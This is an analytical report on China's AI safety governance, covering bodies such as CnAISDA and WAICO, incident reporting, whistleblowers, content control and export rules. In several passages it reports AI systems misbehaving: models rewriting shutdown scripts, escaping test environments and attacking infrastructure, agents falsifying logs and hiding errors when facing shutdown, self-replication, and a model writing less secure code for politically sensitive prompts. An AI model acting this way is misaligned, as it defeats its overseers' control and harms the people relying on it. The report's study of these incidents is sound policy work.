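On the day of CnAISDA's 2025 plenary, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation with a provisional base in Shanghai. Because it had the premier's backing, the new body could be expected to replace CnAISDA as China's main channel for discussing AI with the rest of the world.

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). As an intergovernmental organisation, WAICO has much clearer legal standing than CnAISDA. Caixin Global (2026) describes it as independent of the UN system, though UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and the agreement invokes the UN Charter.

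So far WAICO has not taken over CnAISDA's work. Two days after the signing, CnAISDA held its dialogue on frontier AI, and the hosts still described CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with safety institutes. The two bodies also deal with different countries. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among WAICO's founders. No major Western democracy is a founder, so WAICO gives China no direct route to the British and American institutes.

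Their subjects differ as well. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. He also promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. Graylin and colleagues regard WAICO as mainly a way to give developing countries skills, data and computing power. But one contributor to a discussion by CEIAS (2026), a European think tank on Asia, suggested that WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese and other models. WAICO had only just been founded when the contributor suggested this, and it remains a hope.

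Direct talks between governments have done more to sideline CnAISDA. In September 2026, China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI under their existing trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). After Xi and Trump met that month, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the two sides planned to share testing methods, which is the kind of work safety institutes do.

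CnAISDA has no known role in these talks. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the "competent department" without naming it, Wallstreetcn reported.

The agenda nevertheless resembles CnAISDA's founding document. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, listed questions for the November meeting about which risks count as major and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. CnAISDA had called in Paris for a scientific consensus on much the same questions. Its ideas may have reached the agenda without the association's involvement, although American officials could equally have put them there.

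### Policy entrepreneurs and diplomatic usefulness

Singer and colleagues explain CnAISDA's creation mainly through "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea inside a political system until officials have a reason to adopt it. Fu, Yao and Xue had worked on AI risk for years. In 2021 Xue chaired the body that published China's ethical norms for AI, which called for AI to remain under human control. Yao and Xue later co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control. After Britain and the United States founded institutes, the Chinese experts could present their cause as a way for China to gain a larger role in governing AI worldwide, which its leaders already wanted.

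On this reading, CnAISDA shows that experts can put frontier risk on the party-state's agenda. They also voiced their fears to Chinese audiences. At the state-backed Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". By July 2026 Xi was calling for China to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that warns about the dangers of superhuman AI, collected such statements to show that China was willing to cooperate, so its selection favours evidence of that willingness.

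It is hard to tell how much of this change came from CnAISDA's experts, because the leadership was evidently hearing about the danger from more than one source. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that self-improving AI could go beyond human control. Singer and colleagues do not mention him among the people who built CnAISDA.

A less flattering reading is that CnAISDA is a diplomatic front, which gives foreigners someone to talk to and lets China claim an AI safety institute while Chinese developers face no new obligations. Singer and colleagues partly accept this argument, as they think the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that it had taken "little substantive action" on risks that could affect the whole world. In July 2026, Graylin and colleagues still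 heard from contacts close to Chinese regulators that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information.

This reading is right about CnAISDA's powers but doesn't explain all of its behaviour. China could have joined international talks on AI safety through a body that discussed only privacy and deepfakes, as some other countries' institutes mostly did. CnAISDA's founders chose to write about existential risk, and the government let them do so in China's name.

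The experts' influence is easier to see outside the association. Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai, whom CnAISDA's website lists among its leaders, became the chair and a vice-chair of TC260's AI safety working group in March 2026. Singer and colleagues had predicted that CnAISDA would matter mostly by giving its members and their institutions more political influence. The appointments fit that prediction, but Zhou and Wei already held senior posts and might have been chosen anyway.

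CnAISDA is good evidence that Chinese experts can draw official attention to frontier risk when this also serves the state's diplomacy and places no burden on Chinese companies, but it is weak evidence that they could win a dispute with a major developer. A better test would be for the government to give one of CnAISDA's members, such as Shanghai AI Lab, the right to examine DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models before release and to publish its findings.

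## Incident reporting, whistleblowers and public criticism

Critics fault authoritarian governments most often on the third marker of a safety culture, open reporting of bad news. Condoleezza Rice, for example, predicted that Chinese officials would hide an AI accident. Chinese companies must tell officials about serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but the rules don't require anyone to tell the public. The rules also don't cover many events that could be early signs of a loss of control, such as a model deceiving its evaluators.

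### Reporting an incident to officials

The CAC issued its current incident reporting rules in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. According to China Law Library's translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, the rules apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one. They define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or data and adversely affects the country, society and the economy. Organisations classify each incident by severity and must report those they class as major, critical or "significantly critical".

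| Who has the incident | Whom they must tell | Deadline | What officials do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | The responsible cybersecurity agency and the police | 1 hour | The agency reports the gravest incidents to the CAC and the national police ministry within half an hour |
| Bodies under central government agencies | Their own cyberspace affairs office | 2 hours | The office reports the gravest incidents to the CAC within an hour |
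| Everyone else, presumably including most AI companies | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | The provincial office reports to the CAC within an hour |

If the cause is still unclear, the first report can be brief, with the remaining details due within 24 hours. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the organisation must send an analysis of the causes, harm, corrective measures and lessons. As written, these rules do well on the fifth marker, learning from incidents.

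The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) that the rules create no new substantive obligations. The main duties were already in China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Reporting is also mandatory elsewhere, and in answers to reporters' questions the CAC cited similar duties in the United States, the European Union, Australia and India.

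The rules also give companies some reason to report honestly. An organisation that handles and reports an incident properly may receive a reduced penalty or none, while one that causes significant harm by reporting late or falsely faces a heavier penalty. This resembles the American promise to pilots, except that in China the cyberspace offices both collect the reports and punish violations. The final analysis must also identify who was liable. A manager who doubts the company will be treated leniently has a motive to classify an incident as minor, because minor incidents don't have to be reported.

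The rules don't require the CAC or the company to publish a report, although other laws can require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. Members of the public can report incidents through a hotline, 12387, but the rules give them no right to learn what officials found. China therefore does poorly on the IAEA's question of whether the regulator routinely publishes reports on important safety problems.

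Officials do publicise some dangers, especially when users need to protect themselves. AI Safety in China reports that WeChat users forwarded one warning more than 100,000 times as the OpenClaw agent spread in early 2026. CNCERT later gave separate advice to ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. But advice about a product's risks is easier for officials to publish than an account of how a Chinese company or agency failed.

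### Loss of control and the AI emergency guide

The rules define an incident by the harm it causes, so they are poorly suited to catching early signs of loss of control. If a model escaped from a test and damaged another company's servers, that company would have to report the incident if it was serious enough. If a model rewrote its shutdown script in a laboratory, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro did in Concordia AI's tests, no network would be harmed and the developer would probably have nothing to report. James Reason's account of a reporting culture covers near misses, which people can learn from before anyone gets hurt.

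TC260 published a practice guide on emergency response for generative AI services on 22 September 2025. It is guidance rather than law. The newsletter AI Safety in China divides the incidents covered by the guide into three types: illegal or harmful content, data security problems such as leaks and poisoned data, and cyberattacks on AI services. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts 10 categories, so the newsletter presumably grouped them.

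Companies grade an incident by the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses and the harm to society. There are four levels:

- Level 1, especially major, such as large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security
- Level 2, major, such as a mass leak of sensitive personal data
- Level 3, significant
- Level 4, general

The guide tells companies to set up response teams, hold drills, and monitor their models' inputs, outputs and parameters. When something goes wrong, they should contain it, by suspending the service or retraining the model if necessary, and notify regulators of significant incidents. Afterwards they should review what happened and update their plans and training.

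The guide comes closest to frontier risk in a few brief references to cyberattacks. For example, it counts a chatbot sharing hacking techniques as a content incident. According to AI Safety in China, the guide doesn't mention loss of control or other dangerous forms of misuse. TC260 almost certainly knew about loss of control, because that same month it made preventing it a principle in version 2.0 of its framework. The guide's grading would also give little weight to a model that deceived its evaluators without disrupting a service, causing financial losses or harming the public.

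AI Safety in China expects that the response teams and reporting channels could later handle more severe risks. That seems reasonable, since a company that can suspend a service over a data leak can also suspend one whose agent disobeys instructions. Internationally, the MIIT was among the sources of the *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI* (2026), a draft guideline on managing generative AI security incidents from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards.

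### Whistleblowers

Reporting duties depend on managers admitting that an incident happened. Employees can also report incidents themselves, but the most detailed Chinese proposal to protect AI whistleblowers is in an unofficial draft law. Zhou Hui and other scholars added the proposal to version 3.0 of their AI Model Law in March 2025.

Article 70 of the draft would protect people who report potential major harms, security risks or legal violations, according to *AI Safety in China #20*. Companies would have to set up internal reporting systems, and the central government departments in charge of AI would have to open their own channels. The draft also forbids retaliation and sets penalties for it. It gives deliberately distorting safety assessment results as an example of a violation. Protecting people who report this would be useful in China, where developers write, run and mark their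 own tests before filing.

According to the newsletter, the draft is influential but the government has not adopted it. Two other groups of scholars have since published competing drafts or earlier versions of their own, and no official bill has followed. Even if Article 70 became law, employees would report to the company or the government, and neither would have to inform the public.

No employee of a Chinese AI company is widely known to have publicly accused it of neglecting frontier risk. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, probably came closest in November 2025, when Chen expressed pessimism at a government-run internet conference about what AI would eventually do to humanity, according to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025). Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, wrote that the warning encroached on a topic Beijing had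 spent years trying to bury. But Chen was representing DeepSeek and was not exposing a failure inside it.

Other employees have criticised the industry in general terms. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek, Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and several legal scholars urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" in showing how they make frontier systems safe. Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". Chinese developers evidently let staff discuss such problems, at least when they don't accuse their employer of hiding one.

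The lack of public accusations could mean that employees are afraid to speak. Lee writes that Chinese developers usually worry most about breaking rules on politically sensitive content, which may make their staff wary of any publicity. It could also mean that employees are content with their companies' precautions, or that they have complained but no journalist has reported it.

Chinese developers may also have encountered fewer alarming problems. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese companies might need to speed up so they could "also feel the risks". Speeding up for that reason is a perverse safety strategy, but less advanced AI could explain why Chinese researchers sound calmer.

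There may also have been few Chinese researchers whose job was to look for such problems. When ByteDance's Seed team announced a department for AI alignment and safety in October 2026, Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* reported that it would be the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory. In the West, some of the most prominent warnings have come from members of safety teams. Josh Engels left one at Google DeepMind in September 2026, and Joe Benton had led one at Anthropic. Both joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and warned publicly about the race between the companies. If Chinese laboratories build large safety teams and their models become as capable as the ones that worried Engels and Benton, continued silence would be stronger evidence than it is now that researchers are afraid to speak.

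### What Chinese critics may say

Chinese scholars can warn openly that AI might destroy humanity. Andrew Yao did so at a state-backed conference in 2024. In February 2025, the international relations scholar Lu Chuanying argued in *People's Tribune*, a journal run by the Party's main newspaper, that China should treat existential risk from AI as a national security issue. He also suggested the American AI Safety Institute as a possible model for a Chinese institution.

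Chinese media also report foreign warnings about AI. Guangming Online reported on 10 September that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade, according to a translation by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Four days later the business outlet Yicai published a long article, 刘 (2026), *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, on the departures of Engels, Benton and another researcher. It included Benton's complaint that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. The article discussed only Western developers, however, and did not address whether the same could happen in China.

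The tone changed when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading laboratories to slow down in an essay of 12 September. He also asked the US government to tighten chip export controls on China and crack down on Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American models. The state-backed newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) republished a *Global Times* article in which an expert described Amodei's rhetoric as "hostile" and "groundless". China's foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering".

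Some of the criticism was fair. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was buying vast amounts of computing power and preparing to sell shares while calling for a slowdown. It cited American critics who made similar points. Amodei's proposals would also have hurt Chinese companies, whatever their effect on safety. The *Global Times* editorial argued that excluding China from AI innovation would make loss of control more likely.

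The difference in treatment is clearer when a Chinese company has a dangerous model. In early December 2026, the Shanghai developer MiniMax unveiled M4 and disclosed that the model could combine several security flaws to escape a test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a *Global Times* article, reported the finding, named MiniMax, and quoted an expert who said that such measures highlighted "the transparency and responsibility of Chinese companies". The newspaper had accused Anthropic of building more powerful models while warning about them, but it did not raise the same point about MiniMax.

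Chinese organisations can criticise the models of named companies, including national champions, in technical reports. Fangcun AI published unflattering findings on DeepSeek without the company's cooperation, and CAICT reported weak safeguards in coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. Both criticised the models' behaviour but did not blame executives for releasing them.

Criticism of the regulator is harder to find. No Chinese expert or newspaper is known to have publicly accused the CAC of neglecting frontier risk. Experts, including Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and the CAC's own Wang Zhiwei, identify gaps in the rules and in testing, but they present these as work to be done and do not blame the CAC for them. The lawyers who told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up spoke anonymously. Experts who want better rules can therefore be heard, but it is unclear whether anyone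 could safely hold the CAC responsible after an accident.

### Disclosures by American and Chinese developers

American developers have published far more about their own failures. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI released a technical report of more than 30 pages covering the sequence of events, the models involved, the company's response and its plans to prevent a repeat. The report also disclosed two earlier problems with the same internal software repository. In May, agents used the repository to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Chinese companies must send officials this kind of analysis after a serious network incident, but OpenAI's report is available to anyone.

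OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, Fortune reported that month. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Both companies have also let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and OpenAI made agreements with four organisations, according to the companies' announcements in October and November. The evaluators can publish their findings, but the companies can redact some confidential information.

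China has no known equivalent. The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards envisage outside evaluators and security researchers auditing open models. These auditors can find a flaw in the finished model without the developer's permission, but they can't tell from the model whether employees noticed the flaw before release or whether an earlier version escaped during training.

The American record has serious faults too. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases dated from May or June, so the public learned of many months later. Information Age reported in November that one of OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not find out until September. Benton also argued that outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack only because the agents had reached the public internet. Voluntary disclosure may miss failures that stay inside a company.

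American employees can also be punished for speaking to outsiders. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI denied that the firings concerned safety or speaking out. The researchers feared that the case had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly. They could still take their dispute to the press, so the public could compare the two accounts.

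American states are starting to require incident reporting that had been voluntary. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that California requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. China's four-hour deadline is much shorter, but it applies to harm to networks and data, while the American laws are specifically about frontier AI.

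MiniMax's announcement shows that Chinese developers can also disclose alarming behaviour. The company said it had strengthened its internal security because of the discovery. But it announced the finding alongside M4's other abilities, including breaking modern encryption schemes, so the disclosure also advertised the model. It is unclear how much harm the model did, though a report like OpenAI's would settle that. Antipov (2026), in *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков*, presented it as having attacked its own developers, while Ma reported that it had "demonstrated the ability" to do so.

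MiniMax removed some abilities from the public version of M4 and planned to offer them only to approved research institutions in China. That may limit misuse, but it also prevents foreign researchers from checking the most worrying findings. Outsiders found the problem with Moonshot's Kimi K3 themselves when the model got around a British test environment.

The incident channel that China and the United States agreed to open in September 2026 could carry some of this information between governments. Thorbecke doubts it will be reliable, because Beijing declined a call on an existing crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. The channel also depends on Chinese officials learning of incidents, and a developer whose model escapes a test without damaging a network may have no duty to tell them.

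## What the state enforces, and whether content control helps or displaces frontier safety

Chinese regulators punish AI companies over content, missing labels and privacy, but they are not publicly known to have punished any company over a frontier risk. Penalties are a better guide to priorities than speeches, because they take officials' time and cost companies money. But they exaggerate the difference in priority, because missing labels are common and easy to find, while few models have yet caused severe harm. Regulators would therefore punish missing labels far more often even if they worried about both equally.

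### Campaigns, labels and named apps

The CAC enforces many of its rules through campaigns that concentrate on one problem for a few months. In April 2025 it began a campaign against the misuse of AI. The targets included apps that digitally undress people, voice cloning without consent, services that had skipped filing, and AI-made rumours. In June the CAC announced that in the first phase it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. In the first phase of its 2026 campaign, it dealt with more than 14,000 products. AI products had multiplied between the two campaigns, so the fourfold increase may partly reflect that growth rather than stricter enforcement. "Dealt with" can mean anything from an order to correct a fault to removal.

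Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in its metadata. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the tougher enforcement of 2026 to these labelling requirements and to new rules for particular sectors. Labelling is not simply censorship, because it helps ordinary people recognise fakes as well as helping officials trace rumours.

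Regulators do name leading developers. In May 2025 a cybersecurity notification centre under the police ministry listed 35 apps that had collected personal information improperly, including Zhipu's Qingyan and Moonshot's Kimi. But no Chinese regulator is known to have criticised Moonshot after its Kimi K3 got around a British test environment in August 2026.

Part of the reason is that Moonshot had broken no obvious rule. The filing standard has no frontier tests, TC260's frameworks are voluntary, and the incident rules cover harm to Chinese networks and data. An official alarmed by a model that disables its shutdown script would struggle to say which rule had been broken. But the CAC found grounds to act against DiDi within two days of its share sale, so a gap in the rules would probably not stop a determined regulator.

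### Laws and drafts that touch frontier risk

On 28 October 2025 China revised its 2017 Cybersecurity Law for the first time, adding an article on AI, Article 20, under which the state will support AI research, provide data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. AI Safety in China notes that the article belongs to a chapter on support and promotion and creates no binding duties for developers. Article 20 does not directly address AI-assisted cyberattacks, an obvious subject for a cybersecurity law. The same revision raised the maximum fine for failing to remove prohibited content from 500,000 to 10 million yuan.

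Rules on ethics review regulate laboratories more directly. The MIIT and nine other institutions issued the final version on 2 April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that condition.

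This review comes before the work begins, so unlike filing, it could cover a model that its developer never offers to the public. Its value for frontier risk depends on what the committees must ask. CAICT and another state institute were still planning the supporting standards in spring 2026. CAICT was also considering a service centre that would review projects for other organisations.

A dedicated AI law could create the missing duties, but only scholars have published drafts. Two groups wrote proposals of around 30 pages each, while a third, at Nanjing University, published a 13-page "AI Basic Law" on 9 April 2026 that leaves the details to later regulations. AI Safety in China reports that the Nanjing draft would prohibit uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance and classify other activities as high-risk.

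One of the high-risk categories covers systems that could cause systemic risk through abilities such as automated decision-making, "social mobilization" or spreading across borders. The CAC already uses a capacity for social mobilisation to decide which chatbots must file, so the proposed definition of systemic risk includes a concept from content control. The categories in the newsletter's summary do not mention loss of control.

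Two articles in state media that April argued against a unified law, one on the grounds that "conditions are not ripe". By August, a Foreign Ministry official had said China had accelerated its research into legislation. In mid-October, AI Safety in China was still covering experts' drafts, and no official bill had appeared.

The proposal most directly relevant to frontier risk came from trade officials. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban companies from exporting AI technology for generating or altering malicious code, and require them to get permission to export AI technology that finds software vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry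 says people could use these technologies to attack critical infrastructure or get past national security defences.

The draft also covers powerful general models. Yuyuan Tantian, the state-media account, gives examples of the numerical criteria: more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than two trillion parameters, or abilities among the world's top ten. TC260's five-level grading scheme has no criteria this precise. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the three-trillion-parameter class, would meet the parameter criterion.

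Safety is only one of the draft's purposes. The ministries would also prohibit exports of models trained on sensitive national data and of some chip designs, and the 40 technologies include solar power and biomedicine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) presents the draft largely as a way to keep core technology in the country. An export ban would not stop anyone in China from using an AI tool to write malware. It would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through an API either, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains, although the company running the API can monitor them.

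| Measure | What it requires or would require | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | State support and oversight, with no specific duties for developers | In force since January 2026 |
| AI ethics review rules | Committee review before projects proceed, and expert review of some high-risk ones | Final since April 2026, with supporting standards to follow |
| AI law | Varies by draft; one group proposes a power to suspend high-risk AI | Scholars' drafts only, as of October 2026 |
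| Revised export catalogue | No exports of malicious-code technology, and permission for vulnerability discovery and some powerful models | Proposed, with comments due by 15 November 2026 |

On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. But the ministries put one part into effect immediately, requiring companies to register specified exports in advance while the catalogue was under revision.

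### The case that content control can transfer

On the optimistic view, China has already built most of what frontier regulation needs. The CAC knows which companies offer chatbots, receives test accounts from them and can keep a model offline. Adding tests for dangerous abilities would therefore be far easier than creating a regulator from nothing.

Yuyuan Tantian also argues that research institutes and governments can look for dangers in a leading model even if they could never build one themselves. Training such a model can take tens of thousands of chips, but outsiders can test an existing one, especially when they can download the weights.

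The party-state also has selfish reasons to act. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that a global catastrophe would harm China's rulers along with everyone else, so they should favour a cheap way to make one less likely. China's appeals for international cooperation would also be more believable if it had binding rules at least as strong as California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks.

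The first step would take very little extra work. The filing standard already requires at least 20 "should refuse" questions on each political or discrimination risk. Covering malware, biological weapons and chemical weapons at the same minimum would add 60 questions. Officials could ask them with the company's filter on and off, using the accounts they already receive.

Tests for loss of control take more work, because testers have to give a model tools and long tasks and then watch what it does. Even so, Fangcun AI had results on a DeepSeek model within two weeks of its release. The CAC could run these tests only on the few models that meet the export draft's numerical criteria, rather than on every service that files.

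Rules on AI companions, chatbots that offer continuous emotional interaction, show that regulators can extend their existing regulatory tools to a harm that has little to do with politics. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final rules in April 2026, four months after the draft. Companies may not offer virtual partners to minors. The rules described in University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI* require providers to remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use and forbid them from obstructing anyone who wants to leave. Providers must also carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

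Regulators also compromised in this case. The draft required a person to take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user appeared suicidal, but the final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. The user thresholds would also work poorly for frontier risk, since an unreleased model can be dangerous without having any registered users.

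The ease of adding test questions on frontier risk also weakens the optimists' case that content control helps frontier safety. TC260 could have added 60 such questions when it turned its 2024 document into a national standard. Instead it removed the document's one sentence on frontier risk, so the effort required was evidently not the main obstacle.

### The case that content control displaces frontier safety

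Pessimists argue that testing models for political content takes attention away from frontier risk. Developers must update their main bank of test questions at least once a month. Alex Colville of China Media Project found that 10 of the 17 original signatories of the AIIA pledge had contributed to the standard that sets this requirement. Compliance staff at these companies face recurring deadlines and penalties for failure, but no comparable requirement obliges them to look for deception or resistance to shutdown.

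Over time, companies may also come to equate safety with avoiding forbidden subjects. Graylin and colleagues' contacts in Shanghai described Chinese developers in much the same way. A manager who gets a chatbot through filing has a visible success, while one who delays it over a strange result in a shutdown test has to explain the delay to colleagues with no rule to support the decision.

Chinese research does not fit this account well. Concordia AI's database contains more than 700 technical AI safety papers that Chinese authors published from April 2023 to November 2025, while the CAC was building up the filing procedure. Some report alarming results. Shanghai AI Lab tested 21 models in situations such as a surge in demand or a cut to their computing resources, and more than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

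In another study, researchers from a Beijing university and the state-owned company China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks that could be completed only by doing something malicious, and eight misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Agents facing a possible shutdown falsified logs and hid errors. Political controls have not stopped Chinese researchers from studying loss of control, though a paper delays a model's release only if someone at the company developing it acts on the findings.

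Displacement is therefore more plausible in compliance departments and regulators' offices than in laboratories. Measuring it would require figures that Chinese companies are not known to publish, such as how they divide staff and computing power between political tests and frontier tests. It would also require knowing how companies would use those resources if the political tests ended.

Without content controls, Chinese developers might just release models faster. xAI and Mistral do not have to satisfy the CAC before launching in their home markets, yet both scored below Alibaba and Z.AI in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. Freedom from political tests does not make a company careful about severe risks. I would expect developers to shift the effort they spend on content control to frontier safety only if a law or a customer demanded it.

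### Less secure code for Tibet

Political training might also damage the model. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested this in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations of wording, some of which mentioned subjects that are sensitive in China but irrelevant to the programming, such as Tibet, Uyghurs or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

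DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with severe vulnerabilities in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no politically sensitive words. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. R1 also refused 45% of requests connected with Falun Gong, often after fully planning the code in its reasoning. The researchers ran the downloaded model themselves, so a filter on DeepSeek's website could not have caused the refusals.

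CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught the model to write bad code for these groups, and suggested that training it to follow the Party's line might have caused this unintentionally. Betley and colleagues had reported a related effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. Narrow training can evidently change a model's behaviour in areas that its trainers never considered.

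That experiment supports CrowdStrike's explanation only indirectly, since it began with insecure code and CrowdStrike's began with political subjects. R1 might also have picked up hostile associations from ordinary Chinese text, without special political training. Researchers could test the explanation better by training two copies of the same model, only one of them on political rules, and comparing their code. Perplexity, an American AI company, has released a version of R1 retrained to answer censored questions, so researchers could approximate this test by giving CrowdStrike's prompts to that version and the original.

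R1 dates from January 2025, and the result may not hold for DeepSeek's later models. If it does, the filing procedure's own design can leave this flaw undetected. The developer's tests check whether a model says forbidden things, so a model could pass them while writing weaker code for anyone who mentions Tibet.

### Open weights outside both sets of rules

China's content rules don't cover a Chinese model that someone downloads in another country, and no laboratory can enforce a guardrail on it either, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out. The refusals CrowdStrike found show that some political training remains in the weights, but users can try to remove that too.

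The party-state promotes these releases anyway, for reasons largely unrelated to either kind of control. Cheung and Wang argue that open-weight models weaken the effect of American chip restrictions, help China's chip industry and spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. Tech Policy Press adds that cheap, capable models challenge the business of expensive American ones.

The arrangement makes sense for content control, because an uncensored copy of a Chinese model on a server in Brazil does little to change what people in China read. But frontier risks can reach China from abroad, since someone in Brazil could use that copy to hack a hospital in Shanghai. A government concerned only with its own security would have more reason to restrict the export of hacking ability than of uncensored text.

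The October draft suggests that officials have begun to see this, but its exemptions are wide. The controls would not cover technology that is already public. Companies that publish AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, which Yuyuan Tantian describes as almost immediate. Yuyuan Tantian also says that most AI technology would remain free to export.

Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is an example of what the first exemption could leave uncontrolled. Z.AI has already published the model's weights, so the new controls would apparently not apply to them. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for its own Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos to selected American organisations, Shen reports, while anyone can download GLM-5.3. US government testers still put GLM-5.3 about four months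 behind the best American models on a combination of cyber benchmarks.

The effect on later models depends largely on whether a general model that writes good attack code counts as "technology for generating malicious code". If it does, its developer could not export it at all, and China would have its first binding limit on a frontier risk in open weights. If the ban covers only specialised hacking tools, a more dangerous general model could get an automatic licence.

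Moonshot has set its own limit. When it announced the reduced hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it aimed not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews. The announcement came eight days after the export draft. The published draft was probably not the cause, because Moonshot had removed cyber material from the model's training data, which it could hardly have done in eight days. But Moonshot may have known what the draft would say, since officials had consulted leading AI companies on earlier versions.

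Some advisers on Chinese AI law want more caution. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Zhou Hui, Zhang Linghan and colleagues praised China's exemptions for research and open-source releases, but suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the extreme risks of misuse. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Thorbecke interprets the export draft as Beijing letting the models leave China while making clear that it could stop them.

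The interim registration gives the state a checkpoint for open releases, which the filing procedure does not. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. During registration, the commerce ministry could ask for the results of cyberattack or shutdown tests before anyone downloads the weights. However, the stated purpose of registration is to gauge demand for exporting the technology.

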